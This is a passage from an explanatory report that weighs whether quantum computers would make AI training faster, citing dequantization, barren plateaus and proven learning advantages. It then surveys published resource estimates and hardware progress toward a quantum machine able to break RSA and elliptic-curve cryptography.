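Training an AI model is neither a blind search nor a factoring problem, so the limits described so far do not settle whether quantum hardware would help with it. Many people assume it would. Koetsier (2026), in *Quantum computing + AI + agents = AGI?*, asks whether combining the three might produce some form of artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most of the intellectual work people do. For quantum hardware to make AI much more capable, four things have to be true:

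1. A shortage of computing power is holding AI systems back.
2. Quantum computers greatly speed up the calculations that AI systems need.
3. The gain survives loading the data into the machine and reading out the answer.
4. The machine is large and fast enough for the gain to matter at realistic sizes.

It is reasonable to assume that more computing power makes AI systems more capable, although they also need good data. Graphics chips helped set off the deep-learning revolution, as *Quantum Deep Learning Still Needs a Quantum Leap* (2025) notes, and developers have since kept improving their models with more computation.

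Training a language model consists mostly of multiplying large tables of numbers. The model predicts the next word of a passage, and the training program works out how a slight change in each weight would have improved the prediction, adjusts all the weights, and repeats. Quantum computers are very bad at this kind of bulk arithmetic. If each logical operation takes 10 microseconds, a machine with 10,000 logical qubits can do at most a billion elementary operations a second. One modern AI chip does roughly a million billion multiplications a second, and each of those would take the quantum computer at least a hundred elementary operations. The usual training program would therefore run around a hundred million times slower on the quantum computer than on the chip.

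For quantum hardware to make AI systems more capable, a quantum algorithm would have to train an equally good model in far fewer steps. *The Compendium of Super-Quadratic Computational Quantum Advantages* (Kammerlander, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) collects problems for which there is good evidence of a more than quadratic speedup. These include factoring, simulating quantum systems, certain optimisation problems and some linear algebra, but not training neural networks. The list is selective, so the omission doesn't prove that no such algorithm exists. However, several of the compilers work at Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, which would have strong reasons to publicise one if they knew of it.

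### The linear-equations algorithm and its fine print

*Quantum algorithm for linear systems of equations* (Harrow, Hassidim and Lloyd, 2008) introduced the algorithm behind most hopes for quantum machine learning. Many standard methods in statistics and machine learning, such as fitting a line to data, amount to solving linear equations.

The equations 3x + y = 10 and x + 3y = 6 are a small example. The table of coefficients, A, has the rows (3, 1) and (1, 3). A stretches two directions without turning them, multiplying (1, 1) by 4 and (1, −1) by 2. The right-hand side, (10, 6), is 8 times (1, 1) plus 2 times (1, −1). Solving the equations means undoing the stretch, so we divide the 8 by 4 and the 2 by 2. That leaves 2 times (1, 1) plus 1 times (1, −1), which is (3, 1), so x is 3 and y is 1.

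The quantum algorithm does the same thing with amplitudes:

1. It prepares qubits whose amplitudes are proportional to the right-hand side.
2. It applies an operation built from A, under which the part of the state in each special direction turns like a clock hand, at a speed set by its stretch factor. A quantum Fourier transform, as in Shor's algorithm, picks out the speeds.
3. It shrinks each part in proportion to its stretch factor. This step can fail, and it fails more often when the stretch factors differ widely.
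4. It ends with qubits whose amplitudes are proportional to the solution.

The values of a million unknowns fit into the amplitudes of 20 qubits, and under the right conditions the number of steps a quantum computer needs grows with the logarithm of the number of unknowns. With the best general classical methods, the number of steps grows at least in proportion to the number of unknowns. Secondhand accounts presented this conditional speedup as a general one. The Quantum Insider's *The Unexaggerated Magic of Quantum* (2024) quotes a claim from the website of Qiskit, IBM's quantum programming toolkit, that a quantum classifier can "achieve exponential speedup over classical training" on big data.

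Aaronson, in *Quantum Machine Learning Algorithms*, a commentary subtitled "Read the Fine Print", lists four conditions for the speedup:

- The machine can load the right-hand side quickly.
- It can quickly apply the operation built from A. This is possible, for example, when each equation involves only a few of the unknowns and a suitable memory holds their positions and coefficients.
- The stretch factors are not too different. The running time grows almost in proportion to the ratio of the largest to the smallest, which is 2 in the example above but can be enormous in practice.
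- The user needs only a summary of the solution.

The last condition follows from how measurement works. In the example, the final amplitudes are proportional to 3 and 1, so a measurement returns x with probability 9/10 and y with probability 1/10. It gives only the variable's name, not its value. Finding the value of one particular unknown among n generally takes about n runs, which cancels the speedup. Some summaries take far fewer runs. For example, if every unknown is either 1 or −1, the final state is enough to estimate what fraction are −1, according to *New Developments in Quantum Algorithms* (2010).

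When Aaronson wrote, only one group had tried to check all four conditions for a real application, namely calculating how smooth objects scatter electromagnetic waves. The group could meet the conditions, but could not rule out that an ordinary algorithm would then do nearly as well. The comparison is hard because the quantum algorithm only produces summaries of the solutions to favourable systems of equations, and an ordinary algorithm would only have to produce the same summaries for the same systems.

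The quantum algorithm for linear equations almost certainly offers some real speedup. Harrow and his co-authors proved that any quantum calculation, including Shor's algorithm, can be written as a huge system of linear equations. If ordinary computers could always match the linear-equations algorithm, they could match every quantum algorithm. But equations that encode Shor's algorithm are very artificial, so the proof is little evidence of a speedup on the equations that come up in machine learning.

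### Loading the data and reading out the answer

Leymann, the technology fellow who argued that a quantum computer has an exponentially large space for data, is right that 37 qubits have more than 100 billion amplitudes. That is enough for each weight of a large language model to have its own. But setting them to arbitrary values takes on the order of 100 billion gates, because the qubits start in a simple state and each gate has only a few adjustable settings.

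Loading 100 billion numbers into a quantum computer at 10 microseconds per gate would take about 12 days. An algorithm whose number of steps grows with the logarithm of the amount of data might then need only 37 steps, or less than a millisecond, but the whole job would still take 12 days. An ordinary processor that reads one number every nanosecond can read them all in 100 seconds and do arithmetic on them as it goes. In general, reading N numbers takes about N steps, so a calculation that has to begin by reading them cannot finish in log N steps.

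Reading data out is just as restrictive. Measuring 37 qubits returns 37 bits, and under a theorem called Holevo's bound, no measurement can recover more, so a user could not get the 100 billion weights back out. A quantum circuit with 10,000 adjustable gates also has only about 10,000 settings to train, however many amplitudes those gates act on, so the number of amplitudes is no reason to expect quantum models to be vastly more complex.

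The usual answer to the loading problem is quantum random-access memory (QRAM), a device that would hold ordinary data and return all of it at once in superposition. *Quantum Deep Learning Still Needs a Quantum Leap* describes the technology as underdeveloped. Aaronson raises a deeper objection in a footnote. If each stored number needs its own active piece of hardware, a fair comparison should give the ordinary computer as many processors as there are numbers. The ordinary computer could then solve the equations in parallel in roughly (log N)² steps.

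Some problems don't require loading a large dataset because the machine may be able to generate the amplitudes itself from a formula or a short description, as in the scattering calculation. No such formula is known for the text of the internet, so that data would have to be loaded.

### How ordinary algorithms caught up

Even if someone builds a good quantum memory, the speedup may disappear, because an ordinary computer with an equally convenient memory can sometimes do nearly as well. Finding an ordinary algorithm that nearly matches the quantum one is called dequantization.

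The best-known case is product recommendation. A shop has a table of users and products, with most entries missing, and wants to suggest products a given user will like. Recommendation methods usually assume that people's tastes are mixtures of a small number of patterns, k, such as a liking for thrillers or for cookery books. In 2016, Iordanis Kerenidis and Anupam Prakash published a quantum algorithm whose running time is a polynomial in k times the logarithm of the table's size. The best non-quantum methods at the time took time polynomial in the table's size, so this looked like an exponential speedup for a commercially useful task.

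The algorithm avoided two of the problems above by returning one good product instead of the whole table and by assuming that the data was already stored in a convenient structure. Aaronson described that structure as a binary tree in *Customers who liked this quantum recommendation engine might also like its dequantization*, a blog post announcing work that Ewin Tang, an 18-year-old student, had done with it.

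The tree helps ordinary computers too. Suppose a row of the table contains the numbers 1, 3, 5 and 1. The leaves of the tree hold their squares, 1, 9, 25 and 1. The level above holds the sums of neighbouring pairs, 10 and 26, and the root holds the total, 36. To pick an entry at random, weighted by its square, a program starts at the root. It goes right with probability 26/36, then chooses the 5 with probability 25/26, so the overall probability of picking the 5 is 25/36. Picking an entry takes two steps for four numbers and about 30 for a billion.

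Measuring a quantum state with amplitudes proportional to 1, 3, 5 and 1 gives the same probabilities as picking entries from the list 1, 3, 5, 1 in proportion to their squares. An ordinary computer that can pick entries this way, which theorists call sampling access, therefore gets much of what a quantum computer gets from superposition. For instance, it can compare two long lists without reading either in full, by sampling positions and averaging a simple ratio of the two lists' values there. The number of samples it needs depends on the desired accuracy and hardly at all on the length of the lists.

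Tang's *A quantum-inspired classical algorithm for recommendation systems* (2018) applies this to the whole problem. The algorithm samples a modest number of rows and columns, favouring those with large entries, finds the main patterns of taste in the resulting small table, and uses them to sample a product for the user. *A brief history of quantum vs classical computational advantage* (2024) gives its running time in the same form as the quantum algorithm's, a polynomial in k multiplied by the logarithm of the table's size. The quantum algorithm may still be faster because the polynomials differ, but its advantage is no longer exponential.

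Later researchers did the same for other tasks, including finding the main directions of variation in a dataset and solving linear equations dominated by a few patterns. They eventually dequantized the general framework behind most of these algorithms. Chakrabarti, Herman and colleagues (2026) recount this work in *The Quartic Gap Between Quantum and Dequantized Algorithms for Linear Algebra* and settle how large the remaining gap between quantum and ordinary algorithms is. They describe the data by a number ρ, whose square is roughly the number of important patterns. For well-behaved equations at a fixed accuracy, the quantum algorithms access the memory about ρ times and the best ordinary ones about ρ⁴ times. The paper proves that no ordinary algorithm with sampling access can do substantially better in the worst case, a theorem whose central part was discovered by the AI model GPT-6.1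 Sol.

This result is more favorable to quantum computing than it may sound. With a million equally important patterns, ρ is 1,000, so the comparison is a thousand consultations against a trillion, ignoring constants. A fourth-power speedup could also plausibly outweigh the overhead of error correction. But the theorem excludes the work of building the memory. In the hard cases that Chakrabarti and colleagues construct, the table has about ρ⁴ entries, so loading it first would take about as many steps as running the ordinary algorithm.

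Dequantization does not work for every quantum algorithm. It works when a few patterns dominate the data, because then ρ is small. It fails for equations with a huge number of equally important patterns, including some of the sparse systems that the original linear-equations algorithm handles. It does not apply to Shor's algorithm or the simulation of molecules. It also fails for some tasks that involve a Fourier transform, which spreads information so evenly over the data that samples contain little of it. Aaronson's commentary gives the example of comparing one random list with the Fourier transform of another. If each list has N entries, an ordinary computer must read about √N of them, while a quantum computer needs only about log N steps, provided it can load both lists quickly.

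A statistical obstacle remains even if loading the data takes no time. A model trained on n examples typically has an unavoidable error of around 1/√n, because the examples are only a sample. A quantum computer estimates its outputs by repeated measurement, and reducing the measurement error to 1/√n takes a number of runs that grows polynomially with n. *Statistical Limits of Supervised Quantum Learning* (2020) concludes that quantum versions of the usual learning methods cannot be exponentially faster, because the ordinary versions already run in polynomial time. This argument does not cover tasks that ordinary computers cannot learn efficiently.

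### Quantum neural networks and barren plateaus

Some researchers have given up on speeding up existing methods and instead train quantum circuits directly, much as others train neural networks. The circuit has gates with adjustable angles. A quantum computer runs it many times and measures how well it does, and an ordinary computer then adjusts the angles to improve the score. Researchers can try this without first proving a speedup, and supporters hope that it will simply work, as neural networks did.

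To improve the angles, the ordinary computer has to find which way is uphill. In many circuits, the slope shrinks exponentially as the number of qubits grows, leaving the landscape flat almost everywhere, a problem called a barren plateau. If a 60-qubit circuit has typical slopes of about 2⁻³⁰, or one part in a billion, detecting one takes around 2⁶⁰ runs, because precision improves only with the square root of the number of measurements. At a microsecond per run, a single adjustment would take more than 36,000 years. Ordinary neural networks can also have small slopes, but the training program calculates them by arithmetic instead of detecting them through random noise.

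The cause is the same space of exponentially many dimensions that makes quantum computers attractive. The score measures how much the circuit's final state overlaps with a target, and two unrelated directions in that space are almost always nearly perpendicular. A generic circuit therefore scores close to the average whatever its settings.

In *Does provable absence of barren plateaus imply classical simulability?*, Cerezo, Larocca and colleagues (2023) noticed that ways of avoiding barren plateaus tend to remove the need for a quantum computer. For example, a circuit might have 1,000 qubits in a row and five layers of gates that each connect neighbours, with a score that depends on measuring one qubit. The last layer can connect that qubit to one neighbour, and each earlier layer can add one more qubit on either side, so at most ten qubits can affect the result. The slopes are then large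 enough to detect. But ten qubits have only 1,024 amplitudes, so a laptop can calculate the score without simulating the other 990 qubits.

Cerezo and colleagues examined eleven families of circuits that provably avoid barren plateaus and found that the relevant part of the calculation stayed within a small space in each. The proof that a family had no plateau usually showed where that space was. An ordinary computer could then do the training, although in some cases it first needed measurements from a quantum device.

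Cerezo and colleagues present this as a pattern in known examples, not as a theorem. They built a counterexample, a trainable circuit that ordinary computers probably cannot simulate, but it relies on a cryptographic problem and does not resemble a practical learning model. They also point out that training might start from well-chosen settings in a region with usable slopes, then move the circuit into a region that ordinary computers cannot simulate. A simulation that is efficient in theory may also need more computing power than is practical.

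Others have since tried to build circuits that are both trainable and hard to simulate. *On the relation between trainability and dequantization of variational quantum learning models* (Gil-Fuster, Gyurik and colleagues, 2024) gives recipes for such models. *Taming Barren Plateaus in Arbitrary Parameterized Quantum Circuits without Sacrificing Expressibility* (Chen, Shao and colleagues, 2025) describes how to modify any circuit by inserting a layer of small additions, each with one extra qubit and a few gates. Chen and colleagues prove that the modified circuit is at least as hard to simulate as the original and that, under mild assumptions, its score no longer flattens out. In numerical tests, the method worked on circuits of up to 100 qubits and 2,400 layers. However, the guarantee of usable slopes covers only the settings after the added layer, and the settings before it may need further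 additions, made one at a time. Chen and colleagues also acknowledge that on hardware with a constant error rate, an ordinary computer can predict the output for most settings.

These replies show that trainability and quantum advantage can coexist. But a model that is easy to train and impossible to simulate can still be worse than an ordinary neural network at a task such as recognising cats. *Structure makes quantum circuits trainable* (2026) also states that avoiding barren plateaus does not by itself make a circuit easy to simulate. However, an ordinary computer can simulate all of the paper's plateau-free examples, and the paper claims no quantum advantage.

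### Learning tasks where quantum computers do win

The strongest case that quantum hardware would make AI systems more capable comes from tasks where researchers have proved a quantum advantage. In *A rigorous and robust quantum speed-up in supervised machine learning*, Liu, Arunachalam and Temme (2020) built such a task from the discrete logarithm problem, which also protected Alice and Bob's secret.

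In that example, every number from 1 to 22 is the remainder when some power of 5 is divided by 23. Suppose the hidden rule labels a number "plus" if its exponent is between 1 and 11, and "minus" otherwise. Sorted by exponent, the numbers begin 5, 2, 10, 4, 20, and the first eleven are all plus. In numerical order, the labels look haphazard: 1 is minus, 2 is plus, 3 is minus, 4 and 5 are plus, 6 and 7 are minus. A learner has to be able to compute the exponents to see the simple pattern.

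Liu and colleagues designed a task in which a computer must learn from examples how to label numbers, using a rule based on discrete logarithms. With numbers hundreds of digits long, a quantum computer can learn the rule and label new numbers with at least 99 percent accuracy. They proved that no efficient ordinary algorithm can do noticeably better than guessing, assuming that discrete logarithms are hard for ordinary computers. The quantum learner uses a general-purpose method and needs no quantum memory for the data, but the researchers had to choose a way of representing the numbers that already uses Shor's algorithm. The advantage therefore comes from codebreaking built into the task, and there is no reason to think that English sentences contain the same structure.

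Quantum hardware is a more natural fit for data from quantum experiments, because nobody has to load the quantum states if a sensor or another quantum device delivers them directly. Cerezo and colleagues also discuss an argument, based on widely held cryptographic assumptions, that ordinary computers cannot efficiently learn some problems about the behaviour of many interacting particles, even from labelled examples. This could matter a great deal for physics, but language models learn from text, images and computer code, which are all ordinary data.

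The most impressive recent result concerns ordinary data. *Exponential quantum advantage in processing massive classical data* (Zhao, Zlokapa and colleagues, 2026) proves that a small quantum computer can sort items into two categories, summarise data along its main direction of variation and solve certain linear equations, using exponentially less memory than any ordinary computer given the same number of examples. The proof assumes only that quantum mechanics is correct, not that any problem is computationally hard.

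Quantum oracle sketching builds up a superposition of the data without storing the data. Suppose there are 1,000 possible inputs, and the machine needs an operation that flips the sign of the amplitude of every input labelled 1. It receives a stream of 100,000 random examples. Each time an input labelled 1 appears, the machine rotates that input's amplitude by 1.8 degrees and discards the example. Each input appears about 100 times, so the rotations add up to about 180 degrees, which flips the sign. The totals are inexact because some inputs appear more often than others, but the error shrinks as the stream gets longer. The method needs many examples, and a calculation that uses ten such operations needs about a hundred times as many as a calculation that uses one.

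Zhao and colleagues tested the idea on film reviews and on measurements of gene activity in single cells. They estimate that fewer than 60 logical qubits could match methods that use ten thousand to a million times as much memory. They calculated these figures on ordinary computers and compared against general-purpose methods, not the best specialised ones.

The quantum computer saves memory, but loading the data still takes at least about as many steps as there are data points. An ordinary computer that can store the whole dataset can do the same task in comparable time, and Zhao and colleagues say it may well be faster in practice. A laptop can easily store a dataset of film reviews, for example. The memory saving would matter for streams too large to store, such as the output of a particle collider, or for data that change so quickly that a machine with too little memory can never catch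 up.

These models are also much simpler than a language model. Sorting reviews into positive and negative with a single dividing line is a technique from before the deep-learning era. In Quantum Frontiers' *Unleashing the Advantage of Quantum AI*, Zhao acknowledges that the results do not show that quantum computers would be immediately useful for large language models. But Zhao sees a parallel with that earlier era, when machine learning relied on careful statistical theory. Once people had enough computing power to experiment freely, their experiments led to deep learning, and Zhao suggests that large quantum computers might bring a similar surprise.

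The best argument for keeping an open mind is that theory did not predict how well neural networks would work, and nobody has had a large error-corrected quantum computer to experiment on. But neural networks had usable gradients and hardware that was getting cheaper and faster at the arithmetic they needed. Quantum models first have to overcome barren plateaus and very slow operations. A surprise is possible, but assuming one in a threat model means relying on a hope about future research.

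Quantum computers also have credible advantages in optimisation, for problems with the right structure. One entry in the compendium by Kammerlander and colleagues is optimal polynomial intersection, where the task is to find a simple algebraic curve that passes through as many permitted points as possible. The claimed advantage is over the best known ordinary algorithms, so a better one could overturn it. Another entry, closer to data analysis, involves finding a faint signal in a large, noisy, multi-way table. Training a language model is also an optimisation problem, but its landscape comes from billions of weights and trillions of words, and nobody has found in it the algebraic regularity that these algorithms use. Kammerlander and colleagues warn that, for this reason, starting from a real-world problem and looking for a quantum algorithm seldom succeeds.

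### Chemistry and materials

Simulating quantum systems is the more likely benefit, and it meets the conditions that machine learning struggles to meet. Suppose the electrons in a molecule can occupy 100 positions, each either full or empty. An exact description needs up to 2¹⁰⁰ amplitudes, far too many for any ordinary computer to store, but about 100 logical qubits can represent them. The input is a short list of the atoms and their coordinates. The output can be short too, since chemists often want a single number, such as the molecule's energy, which they can use to work out whether a reaction will happen and how fast.

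IBM's *Quantum advantage through trusted quantum computation*, from July 2026, describes experiments in which the companies Qedma and BlueQubit and the Japanese institute RIKEN observed quantum effects that leading classical simulations could not reproduce. An advantage in useful chemistry is harder to achieve because ordinary approximations already work well for many molecules. According to Kammerlander and colleagues, researchers still need to identify suitable hard cases for calculating a molecule's lowest energy.

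An AI system could use such a machine as a scientific tool. It might propose a new battery material, send the structure to the quantum computer, get back its calculated energy and revise the proposal. Scientists could also use the results to train ordinary models that predict the properties of similar materials. Either use would make AI better at chemistry, including potentially dangerous chemistry, without making it better at writing software, planning or deceiving people. Better materials might eventually lead to better chips and so to more capable AI in general, but that would take years of laboratory work and manufacturing, and the AI would still run on ordinary computers.

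## How large a codebreaking machine must be and when one might exist

Shor's algorithm would break RSA and elliptic-curve cryptography on any quantum computer that is large and reliable enough, so the threat to cryptography is clearer than the potential benefit to AI. Estimates of the required size have fallen from about a billion physical qubits in 2012 to roughly 10,000 in one design from 2026. The best processors have at most a few hundred. The lowest estimates also assume hardware that nobody has built, so it is hard to use them to predict when a codebreaking machine might exist.

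### What a resource estimate contains

A resource estimate is a calculation of the machine an algorithm would need and how long the algorithm would take to run. *How to factor 2048 bit RSA integers with less than a million noisy qubits* (Gidney, 2025) gives one for RSA-2048, the 617-digit key size mentioned earlier. Gidney works at Google, which builds quantum computers from superconducting circuits.

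The calculation starts with perfect, or "logical", qubits. The algorithm needs about 1,400 of them and 6.5 billion Toffoli gates. A Toffoli gate flips one qubit if two others are both 1, and estimates count these gates because they are among the most resource-intensive operations under error correction. The best attack on an ordinary computer needs about 2¹¹² operations, or 5 × 10³³, according to *Brief introduction to post-quantum cryptography in industrial applications* (2026).

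The machine must also be reliable enough to complete long computations. The algorithm takes about nine runs of 12 hours each, and the machine checks for errors every microsecond. With up to 1,600 logical qubits in use, there are about 7 × 10¹³ chances for a logical qubit to fail during a single run. Gidney therefore allows each logical qubit only one failure in 10¹⁵ checks, which gives a run a 93 percent chance of finishing without such a failure.

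The number of physical qubits depends on the hardware. Gidney assumes a flat grid in which each qubit connects only to its nearest neighbours, one error per thousand operations, and control electronics that react within 10 microseconds. On such a grid, the surface code needs 1,352 physical qubits for each logical qubit in active use. Most of the logical qubits are idle at any given moment, and a denser code can store those with 430 each. The total is:

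- 1,280 idle logical qubits, which take 550,400 physical qubits
- 131 active ones, which take 177,112
- a work area for the gates, which takes 170,352

The total is 897,864 physical qubits, and the expected running time is 4.96 days. Gidney rounds these up to a million qubits and a week to leave some slack.

These figures look more precise than they are. *How to factor 2048 bit RSA integers in 8 hours* (Gidney and Ekerå, 2019) calls its own numbers "ballpark figures" with large systematic uncertainties. An estimate can also leave out a practical problem. *Qubit Yield Is Missing From Headline CRQC Estimates* (Ivezic, 2026) points out that Gidney's grid has no defective qubits. A real device with a million qubits would almost certainly have some, and working around them takes extra qubits.

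### How the estimates have fallen

Gidney and Ekerå cite a 2012 estimate that breaking RSA-2048 would take a billion physical qubits, on assumptions broadly similar to theirs. In 2019 they reduced this to 20 million qubits running for eight hours, and Gidney's 2025 estimate reduced it to under a million. The second reduction comes partly from running the machine for longer. Total qubit-days (qubits multiplied by days) fell by only about a quarter, from about 5.9 million in the 2019 design to 4.5 million in the 2025 one. The change still helps an attacker, since running a machine for a few more days is much easier than building one with 20 times as many qubits.

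Gidney saw no way to cut the number of qubits by another factor of ten without changing the hardware assumptions. Nine months later, *The Pinnacle Architecture* (Webster, Berent and colleagues, 2026), from the company Iceberg Quantum, kept his error rate and speed but let qubits connect to others that are not their neighbours. This allows more efficient error-correcting codes, called qLDPC codes, in which many logical qubits share one block of physical qubits. The design's memory needs only about 64 physical qubits for each logical qubit. It would break RSA-2048 in a month with 94,000 physical qubits, in a week with about 140,000, or in a day with about 400,000. The one-day version uses less than a tenth of the qubit-days in Gidney's design, so if the hardware is feasible, it would save qubits without simply running for longer.

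The feasibility of the Pinnacle design is disputed. In *Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities*, Babbush, Zalcman and colleagues (2026) object that it connects each qubit to ten others in a layout that cannot lie flat. They also object that its codes lack extensive simulations and an efficient decoder, the ordinary program that interprets the error checks. Webster and colleagues used a slow but accurate decoder in their simulations and left a fast one to future work. They also had to correct a technical error that another researcher had found in the first version of their paper.

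Babbush, Zalcman and their colleagues, most of whom work at Google, estimated what a quantum computer would need to break elliptic-curve cryptography. This is an easier target than RSA because its keys, typically 256 bits, are much shorter for the same security against ordinary computers. The attack needs either 1,200 logical qubits and 90 million Toffoli gates, or 1,450 logical qubits and 70 million Toffoli gates. Both versions would need fewer than 500,000 physical qubits on a grid like Gidney's. At 15 microseconds per gate, the first would take 23 minutes and the second 18. About half of the work is the same for every key on a given curve, so a machine that had done that part in advance would need 12 or 9 minutes after receiving a key.

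The Google team withheld the circuits to avoid helping attackers and instead published a zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic method of showing that a statement is true without revealing why. The proof shows that the team has a circuit of the stated size for the step that requires the most computation, and that the circuit gave correct results on 9,000 random inputs.

The Oratomic design followed a day or so later. *Shor's algorithm is possible with as few as 10,000 reconfigurable atomic qubits* (Cain, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes this machine, which uses atoms as qubits, holding them in laser beams and moving them around so that distant ones can interact. This permits even denser codes, one of which stores 1,224 logical qubits in 4,350 physical ones. But each round of error checks takes a millisecond, a thousand times longer than on Gidney's grid.

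The smallest version has 9,739 qubits and would take about 0.86 seconds per Toffoli gate, or about two and a half years for the 90 million gates needed to break a 256-bit curve. A version with 11,961 qubits would take 264 days. One with about 26,000 qubits could carry out many gates at once and finish in 10 days, though Cain and colleagues call this figure preliminary. RSA-2048 is much harder to break. Their fast design for it needs 102,000 qubits and 97 days, and a machine with 13,255 qubits would take more than 25 years, judging by their time per gate. The "10,000 qubits" reported in headlines would therefore allow a slow attack on elliptic curves but not a practical attack on RSA.

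In October 2026 the company Alice & Bob published another low estimate, based on "cat qubits". Qubits suffer two basic kinds of error: bit flips, which swap 0 and 1, and phase flips, which change the sign of an amplitude. A cat qubit is a superconducting device designed so that bit flips almost never happen, which leaves the error-correcting code with mainly phase flips to correct. *Shor's algorithm compiled on cat qubits* (2026) estimates that 22,593 cat qubits could break RSA-2048 in 3.14 days, and that 29,588 could break a 256-bit elliptic curve in about an hour. It assumes negligible bit flips and a phase-flip rate of 0.05 percent, and both conditions would have to hold across tens of thousands of qubits throughout the computation.

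| Target | Estimate | Physical qubits | Running time | Assumed hardware |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RSA-2048 | Gidney and Ekerå, 2019 | 20 million | 8 hours | Superconducting grid, neighbours only |
| RSA-2048 | Gidney, 2025 | Under 1 million | Under a week | Same as 2019 |
| RSA-2048 | Webster and colleagues, February 2026 | 94,000 | 1 month | Same speed and error rate, longer connections |
| RSA-2048 | Cain and colleagues, March 2026 | 102,000 | 97 days | Movable atoms, 1,000 times slower checks |
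| RSA-2048 | *Shor's algorithm compiled on cat qubits*, October 2026 | 22,593 | 3.14 days | Cat qubits with negligible bit flips |
| 256-bit curve | Babbush and colleagues, March 2026 | Under 500,000 | 18 or 23 minutes | Close to Gidney's |
| 256-bit curve | Cain and colleagues, March 2026 | 9,739 | About 2.5 years | Movable atoms |
| 256-bit curve | Cain and colleagues, March 2026 | About 26,000 | 10 days | Movable atoms, many gates at once |
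| 256-bit curve | *Shor's algorithm compiled on cat qubits*, October 2026 | 29,588 | About 1 hour | Cat qubits with negligible bit flips |

Only the 2019 and 2025 RSA estimates share both a target and hardware assumptions, so only the difference between those two comes purely from better methods. Google's estimate for elliptic curves assumes similar hardware but is for an easier target. The other rows combine better methods with different machines.

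Hardware speed alone can change the estimated number of qubits about a hundredfold. The Pinnacle design needs 94,000 qubits to break RSA-2048 within a month if each round of checks takes a microsecond. If a round takes a millisecond and the error rate stays the same, it needs 9.5 million. Faster machines can also break more keys. A machine that takes 18 minutes per key could break about 29,000 a year, while one that takes 10 days could break 36.

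### The machines that exist

No current machine comes close to meeting all of these requirements at once. For neutral-atom hardware, for example, Cain and colleagues cite separate experiments that performed error-corrected operations on up to 500 atoms, held 6,100 atoms in an array without computing with them, and created 360,000 empty laser traps. A codebreaking machine would have to match the quality of the first experiment with between 6,100 and 360,000 atoms. So far, researchers have achieved accurate operations on pairs of atoms only in regions of a few hundred atoms, and a recent error-correction experiment took several milliseconds per round of checks rather than the one millisecond assumed in the design. The 11,961-qubit design also needs an error rate of about 0.07 percent, slightly stricter than the usual 0.1 percent.

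The best-known demonstration on superconducting hardware is Google's 105-qubit Willow chip, announced in December 2024. In one experiment, 101 of its qubits stored a single logical qubit, which had an error in about 0.14 percent of the checks. Each step up in the size of the error-correcting code cut the error rate by a factor of about 2.1, which showed that adding qubits removed more errors than it introduced.

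But Gidney's estimate requires an error rate about a trillion times lower than Willow's. If each further step kept cutting errors by a factor of 2.1, a logical qubit that good would need around 13,000 physical qubits, ten times as many as Gidney allows. Babbush and colleagues describe their hardware assumptions as consistent with a scaled-up version of Google's existing processors, but error correction would have to work considerably better than it did on Willow. Superconducting machines therefore need better qubits as well as many more of them.

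They also have to run for much longer. Google ran a smaller logical qubit on Willow for up to a million rounds of checks, or about a second, while an ordinary computer decoded the errors as they occurred. Each of Gidney's runs lasts 12 hours, or about 43 billion rounds. In a simpler test that protected against only one kind of error, Google found that bursts of errors struck many qubits together about once an hour. At that rate, a 12-hour run would have about a dozen bursts, so engineers will have to prevent them or design codes that survive them.

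Trapped-ion machines have fewer qubits but lower error rates. Quantinuum's Helios machine has 98 physical qubits, according to *Quantinuum's Helios Quantum Computer Demonstrates Quantum Advantage* (2025). Quantinuum has encoded 48 logical qubits in it, but with only about two physical qubits for each logical one, the code can correct very few errors. This is therefore less progress towards the 1,200 logical qubits needed to break elliptic-curve cryptography than the count suggests. Counts of logical qubits are hard to interpret without an error rate.

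### Company targets and expert forecasts

Several companies have published dates for much larger machines. TechSpot reports that IBM aims to build a 100,000-qubit computer by 2033, and that Quantinuum aims to build a fully fault-tolerant machine called Apollo in 2029. IBM also plans to have 200 logical qubits running 100 million operations in 2029, and 2,000 running a billion operations in 2033. IBM's 2029 machine would have about a sixth of the logical qubits needed to attack a 256-bit curve. If IBM keeps to its schedule, it will probably have a machine capable of that attack in 2033, about seven years from now.

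Quantum computing companies have a mixed record of meeting their targets. Rigetti said in 2018 that it would have a 128-qubit chip within a year, but five years later its newest chip had 84. In 2020 IBM promised a chip with more than 1,000 qubits by 2023, and it delivered one with 1,121. However, that chip was not much use for longer calculations, so IBM built its next systems around a 133-qubit chip with lower error rates. Meeting a qubit target can be weaker evidence of progress towards a codebreaking machine than it appears, because such a machine needs size, accuracy and speed together.

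Independent experts' forecasts vary widely. In 2024 the Global Risk Institute, a Canadian research organisation, published a survey of 32 specialists. On average, they put the chance of a codebreaking quantum computer within ten years at between 19 and 34 percent, depending on how one interprets the ranges they chose. All but the first of the estimates in the table appeared after that survey, so the same specialists would probably give higher probabilities now.

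People who expect a machine around 2030 can point to how quickly the gap has narrowed. In 2019 the best estimate was that a machine would need 20 million qubits. The largest atom array now has about half as many atoms as the 11,961-qubit design needs, although nobody has computed with that array. Several kinds of hardware are also improving, and only one has to succeed. Dolev Bluvstein, the chief executive of Oratomic, says in The Quantum Insider's *Oratomic Launches to Build Utility-scale Quantum Computers* (2026) that the founders "all previously believed that commercially useful quantum computing was far away" and that their own results changed their minds. The founders have a company to promote, but they are also among the field's leading researchers.

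Sceptics of a 2030 date mostly accept that such a machine is possible but doubt that engineers can build it so soon. In 2025 Gidney did not expect one by 2030, but he still agreed with a draft US plan to deprecate vulnerable systems after 2030 and disallow them after 2035, because he did not want security to depend on slow progress. Caltech (2026), whose researchers worked on the Oratomic design, says that the next step is to build larger arrays while keeping error rates low, which will require further technological advances. The Princeton physicist Jeff Thompson objects that many of the design's assumptions are untested. Parts that meet their specifications in separate experiments can still fail when they have to work together for days.

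Waiting for a clear warning would be risky. Some researchers propose tracking progress through a series of small codebreaking demonstrations, and *Shor's algorithm compiled on cat qubits* recommends a 512-bit discrete logarithm problem as one milestone. Babbush and colleagues doubt that such demonstrations would give enough notice, because they expect progress to come in jumps as engineers overcome particular obstacles to scaling. Once a team has overcome them all, it might go from breaking a 32-bit curve to breaking a 256-bit one very quickly. Teams may also become more secretive as they get close, so the first public evidence of a codebreaking machine could be stolen cryptocurrency.

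Building a codebreaking machine by 2030 would require at least one kind of quantum hardware to improve in almost every respect within four years, which seems unlikely but no longer far-fetched. For one to exist by the mid-2030s, companies would need to do little more than meet their published targets a year or two late.

### Gil Kalai's argument that noise will win

A few critics think large quantum computers will never work. The best known is Gil Kalai, a mathematician at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem. Quantum error correction works only if the error rate is below a threshold and errors in different places are mostly independent. Kalai argues that neither condition will hold for machines of useful size.

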